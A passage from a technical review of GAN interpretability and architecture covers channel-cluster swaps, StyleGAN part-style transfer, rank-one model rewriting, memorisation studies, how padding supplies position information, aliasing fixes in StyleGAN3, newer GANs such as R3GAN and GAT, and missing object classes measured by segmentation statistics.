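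Three clusters were also the most stable choice for a DCGAN, the early design by Radford and colleagues, but they matched recognisable parts less well. One combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the picture, including hair and background. The hybrids still looked good, so a group of channels may not stand for a recognisable part even when the clusters are stable and the hybrids are plausible.

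BEGAN, a higher-quality face generator from 2017, gave one cluster for hair and two for the face. One face cluster transferred the mouth, nose and outline of the eyes, and the other transferred the eyelids and the shape of the face. Besserve and colleagues compared 10,000 hybrids from each cluster with real photographs. With the FID of ordinary BEGAN pictures set to 1, the hybrids scored between 1.02 and 1.16, so recombination only slightly reduced image quality. These scores don't measure how much the swaps transferred, though, because a swap that changed nothing would score 1.

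Swapping a cluster in a single layer of BEGAN had little visible effect, so the researchers swapped the same cluster in two successive layers. They attribute the weak effect of the single-layer swap to the network's greater depth. BEGAN also has skip connections, which carry information past some of its layers, so another possibility is that information about the original face bypassed the swapped layer.

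The same problem could affect BigGAN, where swapping two successive layers also worked better than swapping one. Each of its 12 blocks has a skip connection, and after a swap in the seventh block, the later blocks still receive the first image's latent code and class label.

In hybrids of a cock and an ostrich, BigGAN could change the background while keeping a very similar bird, which an artist-like generator should be able to do. Hybrids of a koala and a teddy bear were less consistent. One showed a teddy bear in a tree, but another showed a single animal with a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour, indoors against something like wood. A swap in the fifth block also produced a bird whose shape mixed the cock's and the ostrich's.

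These mergers are evidence against the idea that BigGAN has one group of channels for "the object" and another for "the background". Texture and colour were separated in the merged bear, so at least some of the recombination affects properties below the level of whole objects. But the mergers don't prove that object modules are absent. The clustering may have split a real module in two, and a koala and a teddy bear are so similar in shape and position that an intermediate animal is easy to generate. Besserve and colleagues also reported no success rate, so it isn't clear whether the clean ostrich or the merged bear is more typical.

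Four image classifiers labeled three random hybrids of a koala and a teddy bear. They all called one a koala but split two against two on each of the others. Besserve and colleagues describe these hybrids as roughly teddy bears in a koala's surroundings, so they interpret the disagreement as showing that some classifiers rely on the background.

### Transferring the look of a part in StyleGAN

*Editing in Style* (Collins, Bala and colleagues, 2020) later tested recombination on bedrooms by giving one part of a picture, such as the bed, the appearance of the same part in another picture. The method first grouped the activation vectors of a StyleGAN by direction, using 200 pictures and a form of K-means clustering. At the first layer with a 32×32 grid, the groups matched beds, pillows and windows in bedrooms, and eyes, noses and mouths in faces. People chose the layer and the number of groups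 by eye and named the groups from a few examples.

The next step measures how much each channel c contributes to each part k:

$$M_{k,c} = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} A_{n,c,h,w}^2\; U_{n,k,h,w}$$

Here A is the activation, scaled so that each channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and U is 1 where a position belongs to the part and 0 elsewhere. The sum runs over N pictures and the H×W positions in each. A channel's contributions to all the parts add up to 1, so a value of 0.6 for "bed" means that 60% of the channel's squared activation falls on beds. Large parts tend to score higher, because a channel with no connection to beds would still score about 0.3 if beds covered 30% of the picture.

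StyleGAN scales each channel by a style coefficient σ. To transfer a bed from a reference picture R to a target picture S, Collins and colleagues computed

$$\sigma_c^{G} = \sigma_c^{S} + q_c\,(\sigma_c^{R} - \sigma_c^{S})$$

The method copies the reference image's style into the target one channel at a time, starting with the channels that contribute most to "bed" and stopping when the expected effect on other parts of the image reaches a limit. The remaining channels keep the target's style.

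The method transfers less than Besserve and colleagues' swaps do. A style coefficient contains no positions, so the bed keeps its place and viewpoint in the target image and takes only its look from the reference. The method therefore can't move an object, but it could transfer looks between bedrooms seen from very different angles, where copying activations from one picture to the same positions in the other would fail. The look did not always transfer accurately, particularly for windows.

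Collins and colleagues reported that the edited pictures were not significantly different in quality from ordinary ones. However, the FID rose from 4.4 to 5.4 for faces and from 2.8 to 4.5, or about 60%, for bedrooms. FID is also a poor measure of quality here, since copying activations directly between faces also scored 5.4, although the resulting pictures had visibly misaligned noses.

Some parts were also easier to edit separately than others. Across 50,000 faces, edits to the eyes and mouth stayed local, but edits to the nose slightly changed the rest of the face. In one bedroom, changing the bed also changed the picture on the wall. Collins and colleagues attribute this to correlations that the GAN learned from real rooms. A generator could store such a correlation by using the same channels to draw both objects, so that changing those channels for the bed would also change the picture.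 *Optimizing Latent Space Directions For GAN-based Local Image Editing* (2021), which looked for directions in the latent code that affect only one region, still described local control as challenging.

### Rewriting a layer's associations

Swaps and style transfers change one picture at a time. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the generator's weights, for example so that it would put a spire on every church that would otherwise have had a dome.

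"Rewriting a Deep Generative Model" treats a convolutional layer as an associative memory, which stores pairs of keys and values and returns the value when given the key. In a generator, a key is the vector of activations at one position before the layer, and a value is the small patch of activations that the layer produces from it. For example, a 3×3 convolution with 512 input channels and 256 output channels turns a key of 512 numbers into a value of 256×3×3 = 2,304 numbers. The layer's weights form a matrix W such that v ≈ Wk, where k is a key and v is its value. The same key tends to match similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers.

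If the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a matrix can store the pairs perfectly:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{T}$$

Multiplying W by k₁ returns v₁, because every other key has a product of zero with k₁. Real layers have far more keys than dimensions, so they can store only a compromise. Bau and colleagues looked for the change that gives one key k* a new value v* while disturbing the others as little as possible. For a purely linear layer, the solution is

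$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\, d^{T}, \qquad d = C^{-1}k_*, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0 k_*}{d^{T}k_*}$$

Here C is the sum of kkᵀ over all existing keys. The added term is a rank-one change because all its rows are multiples of one vector, d. For a different key k, the output changes by a fraction dᵀk / dᵀk* of the change for k*.

Suppose each key has two numbers, with mean squares of 4 and 1 across all positions, and C is diagonal. Its entries are then 4 and 1, up to a common factor that cancels out. If the dome key is (1, 1), d is (0.25, 1), and a key of (1, 0) receives 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the dome's change. If d were the dome key itself, that key would receive 50%. Dividing by C therefore reduces the edit's effect on features the dome shares with the rest of the scene.

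Real layers also include nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues kept the direction d and found Λ by gradient descent. In their program, a user copies an object from one generated picture, pastes it into another, and marks a few similar places where the change should also apply. An edit takes about eight seconds. Later work still treats a weight matrix as a memory that changes by rank-one terms. For example, *Little by Little* (2025) applies this idea to networks that learn a series of tasks.

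One experiment used a StyleGAN2 trained on images of churches, replaced domes with spires or trees, and tested 10,000 pictures. The table shows the share of dome pixels that a segmentation network then labelled as the intended replacement. It also shows how much the picture visibly changed outside the domes, measured by perceptual distance (lower is better). The last column shows how often raters found the alternative more realistic than the rewritten church with a spire.

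| Method | Domes to spires | Change elsewhere | Domes to trees | Change elsewhere | Preferred to rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, restricted directions | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 | – |
| Same layer, no restriction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 | 38.1% |
| Retraining all weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 | 27.1% |
| Pasting pixels into matching places | 70.0% | 0.08 | 46.4% | 0.09 | 8.9% |
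| No edit | – | – | – | – | 63.8% |

The tree edit used one direction and the spire edit used ten. Restricting the directions made the edits more effective and much more local, probably because a less restricted method can fit the user's example without generalizing to other churches.

Raters still preferred the unedited churches to those with new spires in nearly two thirds of comparisons. In a face generator, pictures edited to have open-mouthed smiles did about as well as the originals, which raters preferred 50.9% of the time. However, that edit raised the share of smiling faces only from 78.4% to 84.4%. Bau and colleagues did not ask for ratings of the tree pictures because they were meant to be unrealistic.

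The spire edit was specified with only a handful of examples, yet it changed 92% of dome pixels in 10,000 pictures. This is good evidence that the generator handles domes in much the same way across churches, because the edit probably would not have spread so widely if the generator had stored each church separately. The test was somewhat easier than ordinary use, because Bau and colleagues kept the codes closer to the average than usual, which makes the pictures more alike.

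Two edits produced combinations that the training photographs presumably lacked. In one, trees grew from towers. In the other, the user copied a hat from a rider to a horse's head and marked four other horses. Horses of many sizes and poses then appeared in hats. Bau and colleagues say the training data contained no horses in hats, though this would be hard to check among two million pictures.

Those edits succeeded where the attempt to insert doors in the sky in Progressive GAN failed, but the interventions differed. The door experiment changed only 20 of the 512 channels, whereas rewriting aims to reproduce the whole patch of features that the user copied. A position that receives a complete set of hat features is normal in itself, even if its surroundings are unusual. Bau and colleagues also found that a patch of features rendered in isolation usually produces the same object as it does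 in the full scene. By their measure, this was clearest in layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and from the fourth layer onwards in Progressive GAN. This independence is bound to increase somewhat with depth, because generative fields shrink.

Rewriting also removed an unwanted feature better than ablation did. Out of 1,000 generated images of churches, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. Zeroing the 60 most relevant channels left four watermarks at the bottom and distorted other parts of the scene. A rank-one change removed all the watermarks with little other damage, which suggests that the watermark corresponds more closely to a direction than to a set of channels.

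Bau and colleagues also edited a relationship between objects. When an experimenter adds windows to a kitchen generated by a Progressive GAN, reflections appear on shiny tables. Using 15 pairs of images, they found a rank-one change to layer 6 that reversed this, so that adding windows made the tables darker. They give examples of the reversal but don't report how often it works. The original behaviour matters for the definition of composition, because if windows and tables were fully independent, the lighting would be wrong. Composing scenes well requires both exchangeable parts and rules that adjust one part when another changes.

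### Could the generator be copying its training pictures?

A generator that had memorised its training photographs would also produce convincing rooms. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) argues that GANs are less prone to memorisation because the generator never receives the training images as input. But the discriminator does, and its feedback carries information about them to the generator, so the argument doesn't rule out copying.

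GANs can copy their training pictures when the training set is small. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *When do GANs replicate?*, trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on flowers, faces and bedrooms, using between 200 and 30,000 bedroom pictures. They generated 1,024 pictures from each model and searched the training set for each picture's nearest match, pixel by pixel. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance to the match was below a threshold chosen to agree with human judgement. With the smallest training sets, the generators produced nearly exact copies, and copying declined as the sets grew.

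Feng and colleagues describe this decline as exponential in both the size and the complexity of the training set. They measured complexity as μ, an estimate of how many independent ways the pictures vary, and fitted the copying rate P and the number of pictures n with

$$P = a^{\,b\mu - c}, \qquad n = \alpha e^{\beta\mu}$$

Combining the two formulas gives

$$P = a^{-c}\left(\frac{n}{\alpha}\right)^{(b \ln a)/\beta}$$

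Copying falls exponentially with complexity but follows a power law in the size of the collection, which falls more slowly for large collections. If the exponent were −0.5, for example, a hundred times as many pictures would reduce copying by a factor of ten.

The bedroom generators in most of the experiments on scene structure were trained on about three million photographs, a hundred times the largest set that Feng and colleagues tried. The trend suggests that such generators copy little, but the formula is too inaccurate to show how little. For BigGAN on bedrooms, its estimates of the training-set size for a given copying rate were off by about 2.5 million pictures.

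As the training set grew, people's ratings of the pictures fell and then rose in three of the six combinations of generator and subject, including both bedroom models. The high ratings at small sizes came when the generator was copying its training images. Generators may therefore produce good pictures by different processes when trained on small and large sets.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) searched more widely for copies and found that a StyleGAN trained on half of CIFAR-10 reproduced 361 training images. A diffusion model reproduced 1,280. Both models reproduced 244 of the same images, compared with about 10 expected by chance, so some images are evidently easier to memorise than others, whatever the type of generator.

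Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, distinguished copying from a weaker dependence on the training set. They counted the generated pictures that were near-duplicates of training images and subtracted the number that were near-duplicates of images not used in training. They then shuffled the labels "training" and "unseen" many times, recalculating the difference each time. If the generator has memorised its training images, the difference should be larger with the true labels than with nearly all the shuffled ones.

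Diffusion models trained on 100 images failed this test, producing 483 copies among 500 pictures. Thirteen autoencoders and GANs, trained on 50 to 50,000 images, produced no copies. A looser test found that three of the thirteen produced pictures closer to training images than to unseen ones, which Majhi and Bagchi treat as overfitting without reproduction. These results differ from those of Feng and colleagues, so a small training set does not always make a GAN copy. But the studies used different networks and thresholds, and a sample of 500 would easily miss copies that occur once in a thousand pictures.

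The most relevant evidence for scenes comes from *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), in which Stein, Cresswell and colleagues generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models, including a StyleGAN trained on LSUN bedrooms and a BigGAN trained on ImageNet. Most of the models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains many duplicates, copied some training images. They found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on bedrooms, high-resolution faces or ImageNet, but some models produced bedroom and ImageNet images with essentially the same content as a training image, though not the same pixels.

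Stein and colleagues note that their search was not designed to detect a generator that pastes together pieces of several training images. This is a more serious alternative to composition than whole-image copying, because a collage of memorised beds and windows would pass every test for whole-image copies. Simple pasting doesn't easily explain why inserted doors take on the style of their building, or why hats adapt to horses in different poses. It could still explain some objects, especially common ones in standard views. An experimenter could test this by cutting beds out of generated rooms and searching for near-duplicates among the beds in the training photographs, with beds from photographs outside the training set as the control.

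## Where position and texture come from: experiments on the architecture

Some properties of a generator, such as where it places the parts of a scene, are easier to explain by changing its design and retraining it than by studying a finished network. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so by itself it doesn't distinguish the top of a picture from the bottom, yet generated rooms have their ceilings at the top.

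### Coordinates from the borders

Part of the information about position comes from zero padding. Positions at the edge of the grid lack some of the neighbours that a 3×3 convolution needs. Most networks fill in the missing neighbours with zeros, simply to keep the grid the same size.

Consider a row of eight positions, all with a value of 1, and a filter that adds the left neighbour, the position itself and twice the right neighbour. In the middle of the row the result is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. At the left end the missing neighbour counts as zero, so the result is 3, and at the right end it is 2. Applying the same filter repeatedly gives these values:

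| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 11 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Layer 3 | 41 | 58 | 63 | 64 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 18 |
| Layer 4 | 157 | 225 | 249 | 255 | 240 | 200 | 132 | 58 |

Each layer carries the disturbance one position further inwards. After four layers, all eight values differ even though the input was uniform, and later layers can use them as coordinates. On the 4×4 grid where most generators start, one layer reaches every position except the four in the centre.

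Researchers first noticed this effect in image classifiers. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) reported that position was much harder to read from the features of a classifier without zero padding. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, concluded that padding drives such networks to encode position and that they cannot do so without it.

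Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, extended the question to generators. They began with SinGAN, which learns from a single photograph and starts from a grid of independent random noise. Without padding, they showed, every position in a feature map has the same average value, and the correlation between two positions depends only on the offset between them. With padding, the average at position i becomes

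$$\mathbb{E}(y_i) = m\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}(x_k \notin \text{pad}) + b$$

Here m is the average input, w_k are the filter's weights and b is a constant. The sum skips any weight that falls on padding, and i determines which weights those are. When Xu and colleagues trained SinGAN on a picture of balloons, the normal version put the sky and the ground in the right places. The version without padding still produced balloon-like patches but lost the arrangement of the scene.

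### Retraining without padding

The generators used for rooms and faces have sources of position information other than padding. StyleGAN2 starts from a learned 4×4 grid, and Progressive GAN's first layer computes separate values for each position from the code. Padding might therefore make little difference to them. To test this, Xu and colleagues retrained three designs without it. Instead of adding zeros, they enlarged each feature map slightly more than necessary, so that the next convolution trimmed it to the right size.

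They also trained versions with an explicit position code at the input. One code is a plain coordinate grid that runs from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other. The other is sinusoidal. For row i and column j it lists

$$\sin(\omega_k i),\; \cos(\omega_k i),\; \sin(\omega_k j),\; \cos(\omega_k j)$$

for a series of frequencies ω_k. High frequencies separate neighbouring positions and low ones separate distant positions.

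The table shows the results for the sinusoidal code. The scores for the two older designs are sliced Wasserstein distances, which compare small patches of generated and real pictures at several resolutions. Lower is better for both measures.

| Generator | Pictures | Measure | With padding | Without padding | Without padding, with sinusoidal code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | FID | 5.68 | 6.13 | 5.86 |
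| Progressive GAN | Faces | Patch distance | 4.15 | 8.53 | 5.69 |
| DCGAN | Bedrooms | Patch distance | 19.07 | 31.24 | 17.93 |

Removing the padding roughly doubled Progressive GAN's error. Adding the position code reversed about two thirds of that increase, and for DCGAN it reversed the whole increase. StyleGAN2's error rose much less, perhaps because its starting grid is the same for every picture and already works as a position code. A difference of 0.45 in FID could also partly reflect random variation between training runs.

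The patch distances reflect more than layout. Progressive GAN's error rose most at the finest resolution (from 3.16 to 11.17), where texture probably matters more than the arrangement of a face. The pictures are clearer evidence, since the version without padding failed to produce well-structured faces and the position code restored the structure. Xu and colleagues added that code only at the input, so its success suggests that missing position information caused most of the damage.

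Another test separated the effect of padding from that of StyleGAN2's learned grid. Xu and colleagues filled the grid with a single value, which removed all its position information. The normal generator, which has padding, still produced pictures with similar structures along the borders, while the generator without padding filled the whole picture with one colour or pattern.

Padding also appears to restrict the range of pictures StyleGAN2 generates. Without padding, precision (the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones) fell from 76.8% to 73.7%, while recall (the share of real pictures within the generator's range) rose from 50.5% to 51.7%. Xu and colleagues suggest that padding makes the generator overfit some spatial structures. This could explain why some units are tied to one part of the frame, such as the ceiling units in the first layer of the living-room generator.

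### Moving objects by changing the coordinates

If position codes control layout, different codes should produce different layouts. Xu and colleagues trained SinGAN on a film still of a singer in front of a crowd, then generated pictures 1.5 times as wide. With the coordinate grid, the singer kept his place but became wider, because the same coordinates now covered more pixels. The sinusoidal code continues beyond its old range, and with it the generator repeated parts of the crowd at their normal size but shifted the singer. With ordinary padding, only the borders looked structured, as one would expect if position information weakens with distance from the edges.

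Padding can also carry information about a particular picture. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *High-fidelity GAN Inversion with Padding Space*, kept the weights of a trained StyleGAN fixed and built an encoder that reproduces photographs with it. For each photograph, the encoder supplies values for the padding and the starting grid as well as the layer-wise codes. The perceptual distance between photograph and copy was 0.22 for churches and 0.21 for bedrooms, compared with 0.31 and 0.34 for an earlier encoder that supplied only the codes. The copies also preserved details such as the number of spires more often than the earlier encoder's did.

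Better copies are weak evidence that padding itself matters, because the new encoder has far more values to work with. The borders of the 4×4 to 32×32 grids contain 256 positions, or up to 131,072 values at 512 channels each, compared with 7,168 in the layer-wise codes of a 256×256 generator. Adding as many values in the interior of the grids might help just as much. In a more informative test, Bai and colleagues combined the padding from one face with the codes from another. The result had the contour of the first face and the facial details of the second.

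*InfinityGAN* (2021) builds a similar division into its design, with one network that generates the local structure of a scene and a second that fills in the texture. The texture network has no padding because, according to the paper, padding gives position only near the borders and leads a generator to memorise the pattern for one picture size. The structure network supplies the positions instead. In an ordinary GAN, by contrast, researchers have to find out whether training separated layout from texture.

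### Texture that stays behind

Pixel coordinates can also affect texture, with worse results. In 2021, Karras and colleagues showed that StyleGAN2's fur doesn't move with the animal. They averaged many pictures generated from codes that were close together. If all the details moved with the animal, the average would be evenly blurred, but parts of the fur stayed sharp. They also took the same short column of pixels from each frame as a picture gradually changed, and placed the columns side by side to form a new image. Moving hairs should trace wavering lines across this image, but StyleGAN2's hairs mostly traced horizontal streaks.

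The effect resembles a cat-shaped stencil moving over a fixed sheet of fur. A generator can therefore have units for an object and late-layer units for fur or fabric, and still not attach the texture to the object.

None of the tests on single pictures would reveal this fault. A fur unit could overlap perfectly with the fur in every picture, and switching it off could remove the fur, whether or not the hairs move with the animal. Detecting the fault requires moving the object and checking what moves with it.

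### How the pixel grid leaks into the picture

Karras and colleagues attribute the fault mainly to aliasing, the distortion that occurs when a grid is too coarse for the signal on it. A row of eight samples can represent waves of up to four cycles. A cosine with seven cycles has the same values at those eight points as a cosine with one, so after sampling it appears as the slower wave. The form of this false wave depends on where the grid points lie, which ties it to the pixels instead of the object.

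Enlarging the grid is one source of aliasing. If a layer doubles its grid by copying each value, the row (a, b) becomes (a, a, b, b), and the matching pairs reveal whether a position is odd or even. The next doubling does the same at a finer scale. Together the doublings can specify an exact pixel, as binary digits specify a number. Smoother interpolation leaves fainter traces, but Karras and colleagues found that training can amplify even these.

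Activation functions are the other source. A wave sampled at four points per cycle might have the values 0, 1, 0 and −1. An activation function that sets negative values to zero turns these into 0, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. Shifting the wave by half a sample changes its values to 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 and −0.71. The function turns these into 0.71, 0.71, 0 and 0, which average 0.35. The network therefore responds differently to the same wave depending on where it lies on the grid.

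StyleGAN3 treats each feature map as samples of a continuous image. The network doubles the resolution before every activation function, then applies a low-pass filter to remove detail too fine for the original grid and returns to the lower resolution. It also uses better filters for enlargement, drops the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds at fixed pixels, and computes a 10-pixel margin around each feature map to keep the padding away from the visible area. It replaces the learned starting grid with sine waves, which the network can shift exactly.

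### Measuring whether details move together

If a generator's details don't depend on pixel coordinates, shifting its input should have the same effect as shifting its finished picture. Let z₀ be the starting grid, g the generator and t a shift. Karras and colleagues compare the two results with the score

$$\text{EQ-T} = 10\log_{10}\frac{I_{\max}^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(t[z_0];w) - t[g(z_0;w)])^2\big]}$$

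The denominator is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. I_max is the full range of pixel values, so the score measures error relative to that range, in decibels (dB). At 20 dB the typical error is a tenth of the range, and at 60 dB it is a thousandth. Karras and colleagues regard scores above about 50 dB as high quality.

They introduced the changes one after another in models of 256×256-pixel faces. Each row of the table includes the changes above it:

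| Design | FID | EQ-T (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 starting from sine waves | 4.79 | 16.2 |
| Without noise | 4.54 | 15.8 |
| With simpler training and connections | 5.21 | 19.5 |
| With margins and better enlargement | 6.02 | 24.6 |
| With filtered activation functions | 6.35 | 30.6 |
| With stricter filtering in coarse layers | 4.78 | 43.9 |
| With adjustable position and rotation | 4.64 | 45.2 |
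| With filters chosen for each layer (StyleGAN3-T) | 4.62 | 63.0 |

Removing the noise by itself made no difference, but adding it to the finished StyleGAN3-T lowered the score from 63.0 to 24.5 dB. This makes sense if any one source of pixel coordinates is enough to fix the texture in place, because removing one source would leave the others.

The full-size models gave similar results. StyleGAN3-R, the second version, also handles rotation:

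| Photographs | StyleGAN2: FID / EQ-T | StyleGAN3-T: FID / EQ-T | StyleGAN3-R: FID / EQ-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, not aligned | 3.79 / 15.9 | 3.67 / 61.7 | 3.66 / 64.8 |
| Faces, aligned | 2.70 / 13.6 | 2.79 / 61.2 | 3.07 / 64.8 |
| Animals | 4.62 / 13.8 | 4.04 / 60.2 | 4.40 / 64.9 |
| Beaches | 5.03 / 15.7 | 4.32 / 59.3 | 4.57 / 63.7 |

For the unaligned faces, 15.9 dB means a typical error of 16% of the pixel range, or about 41 of the usual 256 brightness levels. StyleGAN3-T's 61.7 dB means an error of a fifth of one level. The FID scores hardly differ, because FID compares still pictures and a single picture of a cat looks equally good whether or not the texture belongs to the object. FID therefore can't detect the difference.

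EQ-T shifts the whole scene at once, so it doesn't test whether different parts can move by different amounts, as they must when a head turns in front of a still background. StyleGAN3 mostly gets this motion right in the published videos, but the teeth in its faces still don't move correctly with the head, despite scores above 60 dB. Karras and colleagues suspect the cause is the discriminator, which they left unchanged and which may favour front teeth at certain pixels.

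These experiments didn't test Progressive GAN, which most of the work on object units relies on. Progressive GAN enlarges its feature maps by copying values, the method that exposes the pixel grid most clearly, so its textures probably stick to pixel positions too.

### Did the remedy change the representation?

Karras and colleagues displayed feature maps from StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, three at a time, as the red, green and blue channels of an image. StyleGAN2's maps all seemed to record how strong a feature is at each location. In StyleGAN3, some maps instead contained regular wave patterns that followed the surfaces of objects. They interpret these patterns as coordinate systems, which the network needs to place a hair on a cheek without using the pixel grid.

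The interpretation is plausible, but it is based on looking at examples. One could test it by training a probe to predict a point's location on the face (say, its distance from the nose) from StyleGAN3's feature maps, and checking whether the prediction stays the same when the head moves. If the interpretation is right, shifting the wave patterns without changing the other maps should also move the hairs over the skin.

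The representation of visible attributes changed less. Alaluf and colleagues recalculated the scores that Wu and colleagues had reported for StyleGAN2. Compared with StyleGAN2, disentanglement on aligned faces fell from 0.54 to 0.47 in w but rose from 0.75 to 0.89 in the style parameters. Completeness fell from 0.57 to 0.43 in w and from 0.87 to 0.76 in the style parameters. Single style parameters therefore still match attributes better than w does. Edits to w often changed the background as well as the expression or hairstyle, while edits to the style parameters preserved the background much better. In landscapes, edits to the style parameters kept the lake or road in place.

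StyleGAN3 attaches textures to surfaces, evidently without needing a new way of storing smiles or hair colour. Neither study matched its channels to a segmentation network's labels, so it is unknown whether the units for objects changed. On beaches, StyleGAN3 seemed to draw somewhat fewer scene layouts properly, which Karras and colleagues suspect is due to the missing noise.

### GANs of 2025 and 2026

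Recent designs have changed the parts these experiments relied on. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) built R3GAN by stripping StyleGAN2 of its special features and modernising what remained. They removed the network that produces w, the layer-wise codes, the noise and the training on mixed codes. R3GAN trains its discriminator to score each generated picture relative to a real one, and two penalties keep the discriminator's output from changing too steeply around real and generated pictures.

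In short training runs on faces, removing the old features raised the FID from 7.52 to 12.46, and the new loss and network blocks brought it down to 7.05. After full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 3.92 for StyleGAN3-R. Good pictures therefore don't depend on layer-wise codes. R3GAN has no such codes, so the experiments that exchange them can't be repeated on it, though dissection and ablation could be. Huang and colleagues did neither, and they note that the model lacks features for controllable generation. R3GAN also enlarges its grids by simple interpolation, without StyleGAN3's filters, so its textures may well stick to the pixels, but Huang and colleagues report no EQ-T score.

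Transformers are a larger change to the architecture. A transformer represents a picture as a set of tokens, one per patch, and lets every token exchange information with every other. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, built a GAN called GAT from transformer blocks. Its largest version reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet, the best result for a generator that produces an image in one step. The blocks contain no convolutions, and so no zero padding, and receive explicit position codes instead.

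GAT produces a 32×32 grid of compressed values, and a separate, previously trained decoder turns each position into 8×8 pixels. Much of the fine texture may therefore come from the decoder, and a search for texture units in the GAN alone could miss it.

Hyun and colleagues examined what each of GAT's blocks does by bypassing one block at a time in 10,000 pictures and measuring the perceptual change. In the basic design, bypassing early blocks hardly changed the pictures. The features in those blocks were also nearly the same for different codes of the same class, so the blocks contributed little to the differences between pictures.

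Their remedy takes a rough picture from each of four stages of the generator and adds noise to it before the discriminator sees it:

$$\mathcal{E}(x_k) = \alpha_k x_k + \sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\;\epsilon$$

Here ε is random noise and α is 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for the four stages. Only coarse structure survives the heavy noise at the first stage, so the early blocks have to supply it. After this change, bypassing an early block altered the picture more than bypassing a late one, except that the effect rose at the last block.

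All of GAT's blocks work on the same 16×16 grid of tokens, yet the features still developed from coarse to fine, even in the version without the added noise. Small early grids can't explain the order in that version, although the evidence for that order is a visual comparison of features. In the version with noise, the training itself imposes the order.

Bypassing a whole block shows how much the block matters but not whether it handles beds, walls or colours. GAT's tokens have channels, as feature maps do, so researchers could match those channels to objects with the method used on Progressive GAN. Nobody appears to have published such a study of GAT or R3GAN, though researchers have continued to study the insides of other GANs. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, for example, describes removing hair, teeth and eye units.

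A third line of work replaces the short latent code with noise as large as the picture. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) points out that ordinary GAN training accepts any assignment of codes to pictures, as long as the pictures as a whole match the training collection. It adds a penalty on the squared distance between the noise z and the picture G(z), which favours one assignment. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) extends the method from separate steps to continuous time. Because each number in the noise corresponds to a place in the picture, part of the layout could come directly from the noise. An experimenter could test this by swapping one region of the noise between two pictures and checking whether the objects in that region move with it.

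## Missing objects and impossible geometry: evidence from the images themselves

A generator's pictures can also test claims about its internal structure, even for commercial models whose layers outsiders can't inspect. If a generator can compose churches from everything in its training photographs, then people, cars and fences should appear about as often in its pictures as in the photographs. If it works out one three-dimensional scene before drawing it, the edges of a room should follow the rules of perspective and the shadows should be consistent with the position of the lamp. Failing either test counts against the corresponding claim, but passing is weaker evidence because a generator with no separate parts could also produce correct pictures.

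### Counting the objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, compared 10,000 generated pictures with 10,000 photographs of the same type of scene. They ran a segmentation network over both sets and recorded how many pixels each of 336 object classes covered. To summarise the differences in one number, they put the means and covariances of these areas into the formula for FID, in place of those of a classifier's activations. They call the result the Fréchet segmentation distance (FSD). For bedrooms it ranked the generators in the expected order:

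| Compared with bedroom photographs | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another sample of bedroom photographs | 5.57 |

The last row measures sampling error, so StyleGAN's distance is about four times what chance alone produces.

The averages for single classes are more informative than the total:

| Generator | Scene | Objects with too little area |
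|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | Bedrooms | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN | Bedrooms | People, cushions, carpets, lamps, several kinds of furniture |
| StyleGAN | Bedrooms | Doors, wardrobes, people |
| Progressive GAN | Churches | People, cars, fences |
| Progressive GAN | Kitchens | Chairs, stove exhausts |
| Progressive GAN | Living rooms | Coffee tables, ottomans |

The total FSD can be nearly the same whether a generator omits a class or slightly underproduces a common one. Suppose people appear in 5% of the photographs and cover 10% of the picture in each of those. Omitting people entirely adds 5.0 to the FSD, with areas measured in percent. Shrinking the average bed from 20% of the picture to 17.8%, with the same spread, adds 4.8.

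Rarity doesn't fully explain which objects are missing. Bau and colleagues report that the church generator omitted people, although people are more common in the photographs than some classes it did generate, such as fountains. They leave the cause open. A badly drawn person likely makes an image easier to identify as fake, while a church with nobody in front of it looks normal, so a discriminator that judges mostly one image at a time has little basis for penalising the omission. The architecture itself can generate people, since the Progressive GAN trained on conference rooms had units for heads and bodies.

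### Why a low FID can hide a missing class

The bedroom StyleGAN that Yang and colleagues examined had an FID of only 2.65, yet StyleGAN's bedrooms lack doors, wardrobes and people. Borji (2021) notes in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* that FID can detect a loss of variety within a class, but is a poor tool for diagnosis because it combines quality and diversity in one number.

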